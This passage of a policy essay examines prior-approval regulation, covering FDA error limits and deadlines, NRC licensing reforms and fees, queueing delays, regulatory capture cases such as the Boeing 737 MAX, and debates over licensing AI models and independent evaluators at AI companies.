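The usual 2.5% limit was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lenient for the other 5, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar results. Its best limit is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

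The case for different limits is strong, but the figures for deadly diseases are probably too high. The 2015 calculation counts the harm of refusing an effective drug as the entire burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. Most new drugs for pancreatic cancer add a few months of life at best. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the harm of refusing it would be about 0.07 per patient. The calculation uses that figure for a rare type of pneumonia, for which the best limit is 4.5%. It also sets the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every disease, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than most.

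The FDA has other ways to be flexible, such as accepting smaller trials or early signs that a drug works. In January 2026, it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with what researchers already knew. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach in the draft is still to design such trials around the chance of approving a useless drug.

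### When lighter review helps and when it doesn't

Medical devices offer better evidence than the 1962 law, because the FDA has moved some types of device into a lower risk class and left similar types where they were. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared the two groups over several decades. The FDA moved some devices, such as soft contact lenses, from Class III (mostly full premarket approval) to Class II (mostly the equivalence shortcut), and others, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, where a company mostly just registers its factory.

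Moving devices out of full approval increased patents and FDA submissions by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices, and increased the number of companies entering the device market for the first time by 600%. The new patents were also more valuable, and other inventors cited them more often. Small, inexperienced firms responded most. Cost may explain this, since an earlier survey had put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $75 million with full approval and $24 million with the equivalence route.

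Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after these moves. They fell after the moves from Class II to Class I, and the price of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32%. Rogers thinks safety improved partly because companies lost a legal defence. When an injured patient sued over a Class II device, the company could defend itself by showing that it had followed the Class II rules, but it had no such defence for a Class I device. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't escape a big judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can.

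Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were tiny. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* discusses an earlier draft, in which the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Fiedler described the safety results for devices leaving full approval as mixed and somewhat noisy. The devices were also established types whose main dangers engineers already understood, so Rogers's results are weak evidence about a new kind of implant.

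A novel medical device spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the first device to imitate it, according to research by Ariel Stern described in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern estimated that the delay costs the pioneering firm 7% of the revenue it expects over the product's lifetime. Small firms are therefore less likely to introduce new kinds of device.

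But approval can also create a market. Suppose a safe implant benefits a patient by 10 units, an unsafe one harms them by 90, and half the implants on offer are unsafe. A patient who can't tell them apart should refuse them all, so the maker of a safe implant sells nothing. An approver who removes enough of the unsafe ones gives that maker customers. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) formally models how approval can affect consumers' confidence in this way.

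The best empirical support for this idea comes from a comparison of American and European medical device rules. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) found signs that doctors learned valuable information from the stricter American tests. They estimated how much testing would produce the largest total gain, after allowing for higher costs and later access. American policy was indistinguishable from the best policy in their model, while Europe would have gained from more testing. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the possible European gain at 20% and concluded that, without information from regulatory tests, the risk would shut the market down.

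These results are compatible with those of Rogers. Grennan and Town studied high-risk heart devices. Doctors can learn a lot from a trial of such a device, but almost nothing from another trial of ventilator tubing. Mulligan's results also depend on what the approver already knows. Generics are copies of drugs whose effects are already well known. When Congress made it easier in 2017 for them to enter the market, competition increased and prices fell, and Mulligan estimates that the benefit outweighed the harm from a weaker incentive to invent new drugs. Mulligan also credits the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits, but the companies had still run large trials.

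### Why approvers notice false approvals more

When an approver lets a dangerous drug through, the victims can be identified, and they have medical records and often lawyers. If it refuses a drug that would have worked, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families usually never hear of the drug. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, describes these patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, which often argues for lighter regulation, has published a similar argument that fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious.

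The break-even rule shows how this could distort a decision. Suppose B is 10 and H is 90, and the approver gets the full blame for harm but only a fifth of the blame for lost benefits. It then behaves as if B were 2, and its cutoff rises from 0.9 to 0.978. It will refuse a product that is 95% likely to be safe, although approving it would help the public on average. Even unselfish officials may act this way because they respond to the harms they hear about.

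President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for holding up approval of thalidomide. A president would be unlikely to honor a reviewer for approving a beta blocker two years sooner, even if that saved more lives.

The least visible losses happen before anyone applies, as with Huber's pesticide maker, so an approver would miss them even if it carefully reviewed its past refusals. Researchers can only estimate them indirectly, as Peltzman did from the number of new drugs and Wardell did from the drugs British patients could already buy.

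The bias varies from case to case. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and protested outside the FDA's offices. Applicants also know what they lose when they are refused and have good reason to complain, which can push an approver to approve too readily. The single 2.5% limit looks more like a habit than a simple result of fear, since a frightened agency would hardly choose a limit that is too lenient for diabetes and breast cancer.

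### Permission first or correction later

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", a default under which people may try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a strong case that they will cause serious harm. Courts, regulators and competitors would fix problems that appear later. He starts from the premise that it is hard to know in advance which experiments will turn out well. An approver can judge only the proposals it receives, not the inventions that people would have stumbled on while trying something else.

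R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which Thierer co-wrote, applies this view to software. The United States has never had a general regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics, and those industries have done very well. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an official assessment could be out of date before it was finished. Agencies can already recall unsafe products. Each formal approval would give opponents another chance to block progress.

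The best reply is that correcting mistakes later works only if people notice the harm in time, can trace it to its cause and can still do something about it. A bug that crashes a phone meets all three conditions, but asbestos met none for decades because the cancers appeared long after people had breathed the dust. Courts also can't do much if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Rogers's results fit this objection, since safety improved mainly among firms that had enough money to lose.

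The argument for precaution is strongest when harm is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value, when people expect to learn more. A government that postpones a dam can still build it next year, but it can't recover a valley once it's flooded. Option value is also why Carpenter's approver waits.

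Being able to withdraw a product after approval can greatly lower the break-even cutoff. Suppose again that B is 10 and H is 90. If the approver could spot an unsafe product and remove it after a tenth of the harm, H would fall to 9 and the cutoff would fall from 0.9 to about 0.47. If nobody could stop the harm once it began, the cutoff would stay at 0.9. An approver with good monitoring and the power to recall products quickly can therefore accept much weaker evidence of safety.

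The most serious objection to precaution is that the harm from delay can be irreversible too. A patient who dies in March gets no benefit from a drug approved in June. Waiting also has option value only if somebody learns something from it. If the approver refuses a product and nobody runs another trial, the approver will know no more next year than it does now, and some risks appear only after very wide use, which a refusal prevents.

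Precaution also becomes hard to limit when the feared harm is enormous. If B is 10 per use and H is 10 million, a product breaks even at a failure rate of one in a million, and the approver would need about 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate. If the harm could happen only once, such as the release of a new disease, the approver could not run the trials at all. It would have to rely on understanding how the product works, as the NRC did with the AP1000's cooling system. Because people can imagine almost any invention causing a catastrophe, the approver also needs some evidence that the catastrophe could really happen before it uses such a large H.

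## Queues, deadlines and fees

An approver who judges every application correctly can still do harm by taking too long. As an approver gets busier, delays grow faster than most people expect.

### Why delays grow before the approver is full

Suppose an approver can decide 10 cases a year and receives 8. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from application to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

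which is half a year here. Each review takes only about five weeks, so an application spends most of that time waiting. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a year, the average time rises to two years and about 19 applications are pending at any moment. If 10 or more arrive each year, the backlog never stops growing.

A queue forms even when the approver has spare time overall, because work comes unevenly. Three applications may arrive in the same week, or one hard case may take six months. An approver that is free 20% of the time soon clears the backlog, but one that is free 5% of the time may take years.

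The formula assumes that applications arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that a single team reviews them one at a time, and that no applicant withdraws. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five weeks, the average time with 9.5 arrivals would be about one year instead of two. Real agencies have many teams working at once, so the formula predicts actual delays poorly. But delays climb steeply near full capacity in most kinds of queue.

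A small change in capacity can therefore make a large difference. With 9.5 arrivals a year, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from two years to eight months. The approver could add that capacity by hiring people or by spending 9% less time on each case.

### Reactor reviews and their price

The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle Unit 3. The safety evaluation, in which staff check the applicant's analysis of the plant, is typically the longest part of a review, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026).

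Applicants pay for that work by the hour, because Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the standard rate from $318 to $337 an hour. The agency calculates the rate by dividing part of its budget by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work. That part of the budget fell, but the rate rose because the agency had budgeted for about 121 fewer of those staff. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports that applicants with advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour for certain work, because Congress removed most of the overheads from their rate.

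These fees are small compared with the cost of a reactor. A review that took 40,000 hours would cost about $13.5 million at the standard rate and $6.2 million at the reduced one. Preparing the evidence can cost far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its first design certification application.

In the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors and accused it of dragging out reviews to maximise its fees. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

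The NRC has less reason to do that than the order suggests. Congress sets the agency's budget. For 2026, the NRC expected to collect $188 million for specific services and $631 million in annual fees from existing licence holders. If it billed an applicant for more hours, it would mostly have to charge everyone else less. The number of completed reactors is also a poor measure of the NRC's output. It licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities have finished only the two at Vogtle. Natural gas was cheap, and demand for electricity had stopped growing.

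### How much of the cost comes from licensing

A delay costs more the later it comes in a project. At 8% interest, a year's delay costs a company $40 million in interest if it has spent $500 million by the time it applies for a licence, and $800 million if it has already spent $10 billion on construction.

Most of Vogtle's delay came after the licence. The owners expected the two reactors to cost about $14 billion and to start up in 2016 and 2017. They cost more than $30 billion and started up in 2023 and 2024, after the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. But the licence date can't be used to separate regulatory costs from other costs, because builders have to follow the NRC's rules and get licence amendments approved until the plant is finished.

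Researchers disagree about how much those rules add to costs. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the real cost of building American nuclear plants more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and mainly blamed the growing list of safety requirements. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) put more weight on how companies managed construction, attributing over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. They also found that the cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

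The two explanations overlap. If the NRC changes a rule and an engineer has to redraw the pipework, the engineer's time counts as a soft cost. Comparing countries avoids some of this problem. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Korean companies repeatedly built similar designs. Prior approval therefore doesn't have to make reactors expensive, but it probably does when requirements keep changing during construction. The executive order requires the NRC to set a high bar for demanding design changes at that stage, which may save more money than faster reviews will.

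### Speeding up the NRC

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. According to the law firm Pillsbury, for certain applications the act gives staff 18 months to finish their review and the commissioners 25 months to make a final decision, both counted from the date the NRC accepts the application. The executive order of May 2025 called for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on keeping an old one running. It directed the NRC to enforce these deadlines by capping its fees. It also ordered staff cuts, but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

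The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted fee caps but has left binding deadlines to a later rule. Its schedules now allow 18 months for the safety evaluation of a new reactor, and the final decision comes after that. Since October 2026, the agency has had to absorb the extra cost if a review exceeds its fee cap, unless the applicant caused the overrun. The review continues past the cap, and the company can't build until the NRC approves.

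The other changes affect how applications move through the agency. The NRC issued Part 53 almost two years before the deadline Congress had set (NRC, 2026). Developers of reactors not cooled by water will no longer have to request exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. In October 2026 the NRC also changed its contested hearings, which had often taken years, so that they start while staff are still reviewing the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a target of about a year for most cases. Other rules are late. The order set a November 2026 deadline for all of them, but a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts the final rules on radiation protection and environmental review in February 2027.

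NRC reviews have become faster. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC had planned to finish by August 2026 but completed the safety review in December 2025, 11% under budget according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. It approved the construction permit in March 2026, the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The next review was faster. The NRC accepted an application for a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in July 2025 and finished the safety evaluation less than a year later, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). The permit still needed a hearing and a vote by the commissioners.

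It's hard to say how much of this the reforms caused. The NRC officially counts review time only from when it accepts an application, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* mentions years of work with the agency before TerraPower applied. The Clinch River site had held an early site permit since 2019. Reviews had also begun to speed up before the executive order. In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor, about two years after accepting the application.

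The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* argues that staff cut the Kemmerer review short under political pressure. Finishing early doesn't prove that they missed anything, but a review can also end sooner by postponing difficult work, since a construction permit can leave safety questions for the operating licence.

The loss of experienced reviewers is a more general worry. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but the NRC had used only the power to award bonuses, which went to 18 people. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell calling the situation "an unsustainable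 dynamic". He said that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced people.

Review times alone can't show whether an agency with fewer experts is deciding faster because it has become more efficient, dropped other work or checked less. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether the NRC had assessed their combined effect on safety. One of them would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which would change what an applicant has to prove as well as how long it waits for an answer.

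### What user fees bought the FDA

Drug approval has a much longer record of working to deadlines. Before 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews, and the agency often took over two years to decide on a drug, despite its 180-day deadline. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay for reviews. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in the first year to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026.

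Congress added drug companies' fees to the FDA's existing budget, and the fees paid for several hundred more staff. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months. A decision can be a letter that lists what is wrong with the application, so the FDA can meet its target without approving the drug.

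GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The extra staff probably mattered more than where the money came from. Carpenter and other researchers found in 2003 that more reviewers meant faster approvals whether companies or taxpayers paid them. (Dependence on applicants' money may still influence an approver's decisions, which is a question about capture.)

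### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how review deadlines affected drug safety. After 1992, FDA approvals clustered in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

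FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the study's data were wrong, and that the difference was not statistically significant once they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and defended their conclusion. Difficult applications take longest and so tend to reach the deadline, which could also explain the difference. But difficulty alone should make drugs approved after the deadline look at least as risky as those approved just before it.

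Later studies mostly support the original finding, though with a smaller effect. Carpenter and a different group of co-authors found the same pattern in 2012 with more data. In 2017 Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological products approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems found in the others. Those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer. Some of the quickly reviewed products were probably easy cases, but the result suggests that approving a product as time runs out is more dangerous than approving it quickly. Cohen, Gurun and Li reported in 2021 that approvals also surge in December and at the end of each month, when no law requires a decision, and that drugs approved then cause more harm.

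The faster reviews still seem to have been worth it. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using worst-case assumptions, they estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. That figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap between the two estimates is wide, and the FDA could reduce the harm by allowing a short extension when a reviewer raises a serious question late.

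### Other ways to shorten the queue

Each remedy for a long queue costs money or gives up some of the protection that review provides.

| Remedy | How it shortens the wait | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Adds capacity | Money, and experts' time while they train new reviewers |
| Deadlines | Push the approver to decide sooner | Care in cases that run out of time |
| Deemed approval | Clears cases the approver has not decided | Any completed review of those cases |
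| Priority lanes | Move chosen cases to the front | Other applicants' time |
| General permits | Take routine cases out of the queue | Knowledge of each applicant's plans |
| Outside reviewers | Add capacity the approver does not employ | Some of the approver's control over the evidence |
| AI tools | Speed up reading and drafting | Some of the reviewers' own familiarity with the evidence |

Deemed approval gives up the most scrutiny, because an application takes effect if the approver misses the deadline. If 12 applications arrive each year and the approver can decide only 10, at least 2 will take effect without a decision, and they won't necessarily be the safest 2. A company with weak evidence could file when the approver is busiest or send more paper than anyone can read in time. The approver can prevent automatic approval by calling an application incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with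 thalidomide, but then companies lose the certainty that the deadline was meant to give them.

Priority lanes help some applicants at the expense of others. Suppose again that capacity is 10 applications a year and 9.5 arrive, and that 2 of those go to the front of the queue. Those 2 would get a decision in about 11 weeks on average. The rest would wait about two and a half years instead of two, and the overall average would stay the same. This is a good trade if the 2 are drugs for a deadly disease with no treatment. It is harder to defend when a company can buy its place. Since 2007, Congress has rewarded companies that develop certain neglected drugs with vouchers for a faster review of another drug. The companies can sell these vouchers, and one sold for $350 million in 2015.

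General permits suit common activities that are similar and do little harm individually. Biber and Ruhl see them as an answer to many complaints about slow and arbitrary permitting. In 2002 Sunding and Zilberman found that applicants for individual permits to fill American wetlands spent an average of 788 days and about $272,000, compared with 313 days and $29,000 for a general permit. Part of the gap exists because larger and more complicated projects need individual permits. The approver also has to track the combined harm from projects under general permits, since many small projects can drain a wetland that no single one would damage much.

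The executive order asks the NRC to consider general licences for microreactors, which are small enough for a factory to build in large numbers. The agency's proposed rule could allow it to license one within six months to a year, according to *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026). If the reactors are identical, reviewing the fiftieth as thoroughly as the first would teach the NRC very little about the design. But every copy would share any flaw that the first review missed, and the NRC would still have to check each site.

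Other agencies can take over part of a review. Under a final rule from October 2026, the NRC can rely on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told senators in May that the agency would look at the departments' test data but not repeat the tests. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2026) and 12 other organisations objected that the proposed version of the rule would let designs bypass the safety review that the law requires.

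Reusing a sound test of reactor fuel saves time and adds little risk. Relying on another agency's judgement is riskier. The Department of Energy helps pay for some of these reactors, and Congress created the NRC in the 1970s partly to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it. A demonstration reactor may also run briefly on a remote federal site, while a commercial one may run for decades near a town.

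The approving agencies have also started using AI. The FDA gave its staff a tool called Elsa in June 2025 to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review trial plans. In December 2025 it added AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. Some employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa had made up studies, so reviewers have to check its answers against the application. At the NRC, the deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews. Graham (2026) reports a saving of months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

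Reviewers using AI may finish sooner but miss more problems. An agency could test this by giving the same applications to two teams, one with the tools and one without, and comparing what they catch. AI can do little to shorten approval steps that depend on the physical world, such as waiting a year to see whether patients develop a side effect.

If the tools did cut the time per case by a fifth without any loss of care, capacity would rise from 10 cases a year to 12.5. With 9.5 arrivals a year, the average time would fall from two years to four months. But applicants can also use AI to write applications, and if they sent in 12 a year, the average would return to two years.

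## Capture of the approving body

Drug companies' fees shortened the FDA's reviews but also left the agency dependent on the companies it judges. That dependence creates a risk of capture, in which someone steers an approver's decisions toward interests other than the public's. An applicant wants its own product approved. An incumbent, a firm that already sells in the market, wants its rivals refused or delayed. An officeholder may want money, loyalty or favours, and can withhold approval to get them.

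### Why a forbidding default raises the stakes

A firm that needs prior approval has more reason to influence the regulator's decision than a firm facing a new safety standard, because a refusal can shut it out of the whole market, while a new standard usually only adds compliance costs.

Incumbents may have even more reason than applicants to try to influence the approver. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year as the only seller of an approved device. If the approver lets a rival in, each company will earn $40 million, and lower prices will save ten million customers $5 each. The incumbent would lose $60 million a year and the rival would gain only $40 million, so the incumbent can afford to spend more on lawyers and lobbyists. A refusal would cost customers $50 million in total, but each would lose only $5, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist.

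The incumbent's task is also easier when the law forbids by default, because it only has to keep the approver unsure about a rival's product rather than prove the product dangerous. Brand-name drug companies often petition the FDA to demand more evidence from generic rivals. Carrier and Minniti reported in 2016 that the agency had denied 92% of such petitions over the previous five years. Even a petition with no chance of success can be profitable if it delays a rival for a few months.

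Officeholders gain leverage over applicants who can't go ahead without their approval. In September 1972 President Nixon told aides, on tape, that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers, some of them with ties to Nixon, had contested the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at over a million dollars. Any official who can hold up an AI model, as the US government did in 2026, has the same kind of leverage.

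Some broader evidence suggests that officials profit from permission requirements. In 2002, Djankov and colleagues compared the official steps for starting a business in 85 countries. An entrepreneur needed 2 procedures and 2 days in Canada, but 19 procedures and 149 working days in Mozambique. Countries with more procedures had more corruption, and their products were no better. Corrupt governments may also regulate badly for other reasons.

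### Stigler's theory and Carpenter's reply

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do alone, such as fixing prices and keeping out newcomers. Politicians need votes and money, and a small group with a lot at stake can organise to supply them. The public loses more in total, but each person loses too little to make it worth finding out what is happening.

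Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938. But his own statistical test on occupational licences gave the theory only weak support.

Carpenter's model of a cautious approver explains why approvals take so long, and it is also a reply to Stigler. An approver that cares only about its reputation for protecting the public can still favour large, established firms, because it knows more about them from their earlier applications. It also hurries drugs for diseases that have no treatment, which favours whichever company develops one first.

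Suppose an approver wants to be 95% sure that a drug works. It starts out 90% sure of an established company's drug, because nine in ten of the company's past drugs have worked, and 50% sure of a newcomer's, because the newcomer has no record. Both drugs pass a trial that detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. The approver is now 99.4% sure of the established company's drug and 94.7% sure of the newcomer's, so it approves the first and asks the newcomer for another trial. The newcomer has to pay more to enter the market, even though nobody has bribed or lobbied the approver.

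Slow decisions and an advantage for large firms therefore fit both theories. Outcomes after approval are more informative. If an approver lowers its standard for favoured firms, their products should cause more trouble later. In the example, the established company's approved drugs would fail less often than the newcomer's, which points away from capture. But averages can mislead, because a company's many excellent products could mask a few bad ones approved under a lower standard, so a better test compares only borderline cases.

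Researchers can also look at whom the approver responds to. Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and when its richest patient group had more money. A 2017 survey by McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83% of the largest American patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, so the FDA may have been responding partly to industry rather than only to the public.

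In 2014, Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. An accuser should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the change. A friendly relationship between a regulator and a firm doesn't meet this standard.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

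The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work. Boeing chose and paid them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

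Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. An early safety analysis assumed that it could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and several FAA engineers did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

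A House of Representatives committee investigated and published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did the FAA's work and answered the survey, 39% reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. That evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. But part of the failure was deception. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of them the following year.)

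Delegation has a practical defence. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. From 2009 until early 2018, while manufacturers did much of the checking, no passenger died in an accident on an American airline.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing selects to act for it, Boeing's managers may not interfere with them, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems like MCAS. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. An expert review the next month found that Boeing had made retaliation against the employees acting for the FAA harder but not impossible. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing do some of the final inspections again,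 in alternate weeks.

### Reviewers who go to work for industry

Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. In 2018, the journal *Science* looked at 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left the agency, and found that 11 worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated.

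These counts show an opportunity for capture, but neither study tested whether the reviewers had been lenient. Cancer specialists have few other places to work, and a company might want a reviewer known for finding weaknesses in an application.

The patent office offers a better test, because thousands of examiners there do similar work. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less. But deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement cases. Winning hard cases makes a lawyer more attractive to employers, but a patent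 examiner may impress them more by granting patents.

### When the incumbents are the approver

American states require licences for many occupations, and often let people who already hold the licence run the board that grants it. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the dental board were practising dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by people in the trade is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

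The share of American workers who need a licence rose from about 5% in the 1950s to about a quarter by 2008. Kleiner and Krueger estimated in 2013 that having a licence was associated with 18% higher pay. Blair and Chung (2019) compared workers on either side of state borders and found that licensing cut the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

Higher pay alone doesn't prove capture, since training can make people better at their jobs. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) tried to account for this, and estimated that customers valued licensed work more, enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices, but that licensing still destroyed about 12% of the total value the occupation created. Their estimate covers occupations that some states license and others don't, so it is little help in judging the licensing of surgeons, which every state requires. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that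 early American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced deaths in childbirth by 6% to 7%.

### Whether AI companies want licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". His testimony, quoted by the AI Now Institute, also called for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass before release. A leading company was asking for a barrier to later entrants, as Stigler would have predicted. The R Street Institute argued that incumbents who help design the first AI rules would benefit from raising their rivals' costs, and that a new agency would probably favour today's leading AI companies and hold back other models, such as open-source ones. There is a precedent in drug approval, where the 1962 law probably hurt small companies most.

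Altman said at the time that licensing should not apply to smaller models. That exemption would spare most start-ups but still burden a new company trying to catch up. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licensing mainly to exclude its rivals would have had no obvious reason to stop supporting it, unless it decided that its strongest rivals could get licences too.

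Other evidence suggests that AI companies have mostly sought lighter rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies' agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, and their influence over academics in ten. These interviews are evidence of what experts fear, but they don't measure how much influence companies have. A selfish motive also doesn't make a proposal wrong, since licensing could protect both the public and the companies that ask for it.

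### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even without a licensing agency, two AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their work from inside. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised such access, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had started work with this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators are not approvers, because they cannot stop a model's release. But an approver that relied on their reports would also depend on the terms under which they wrote them.

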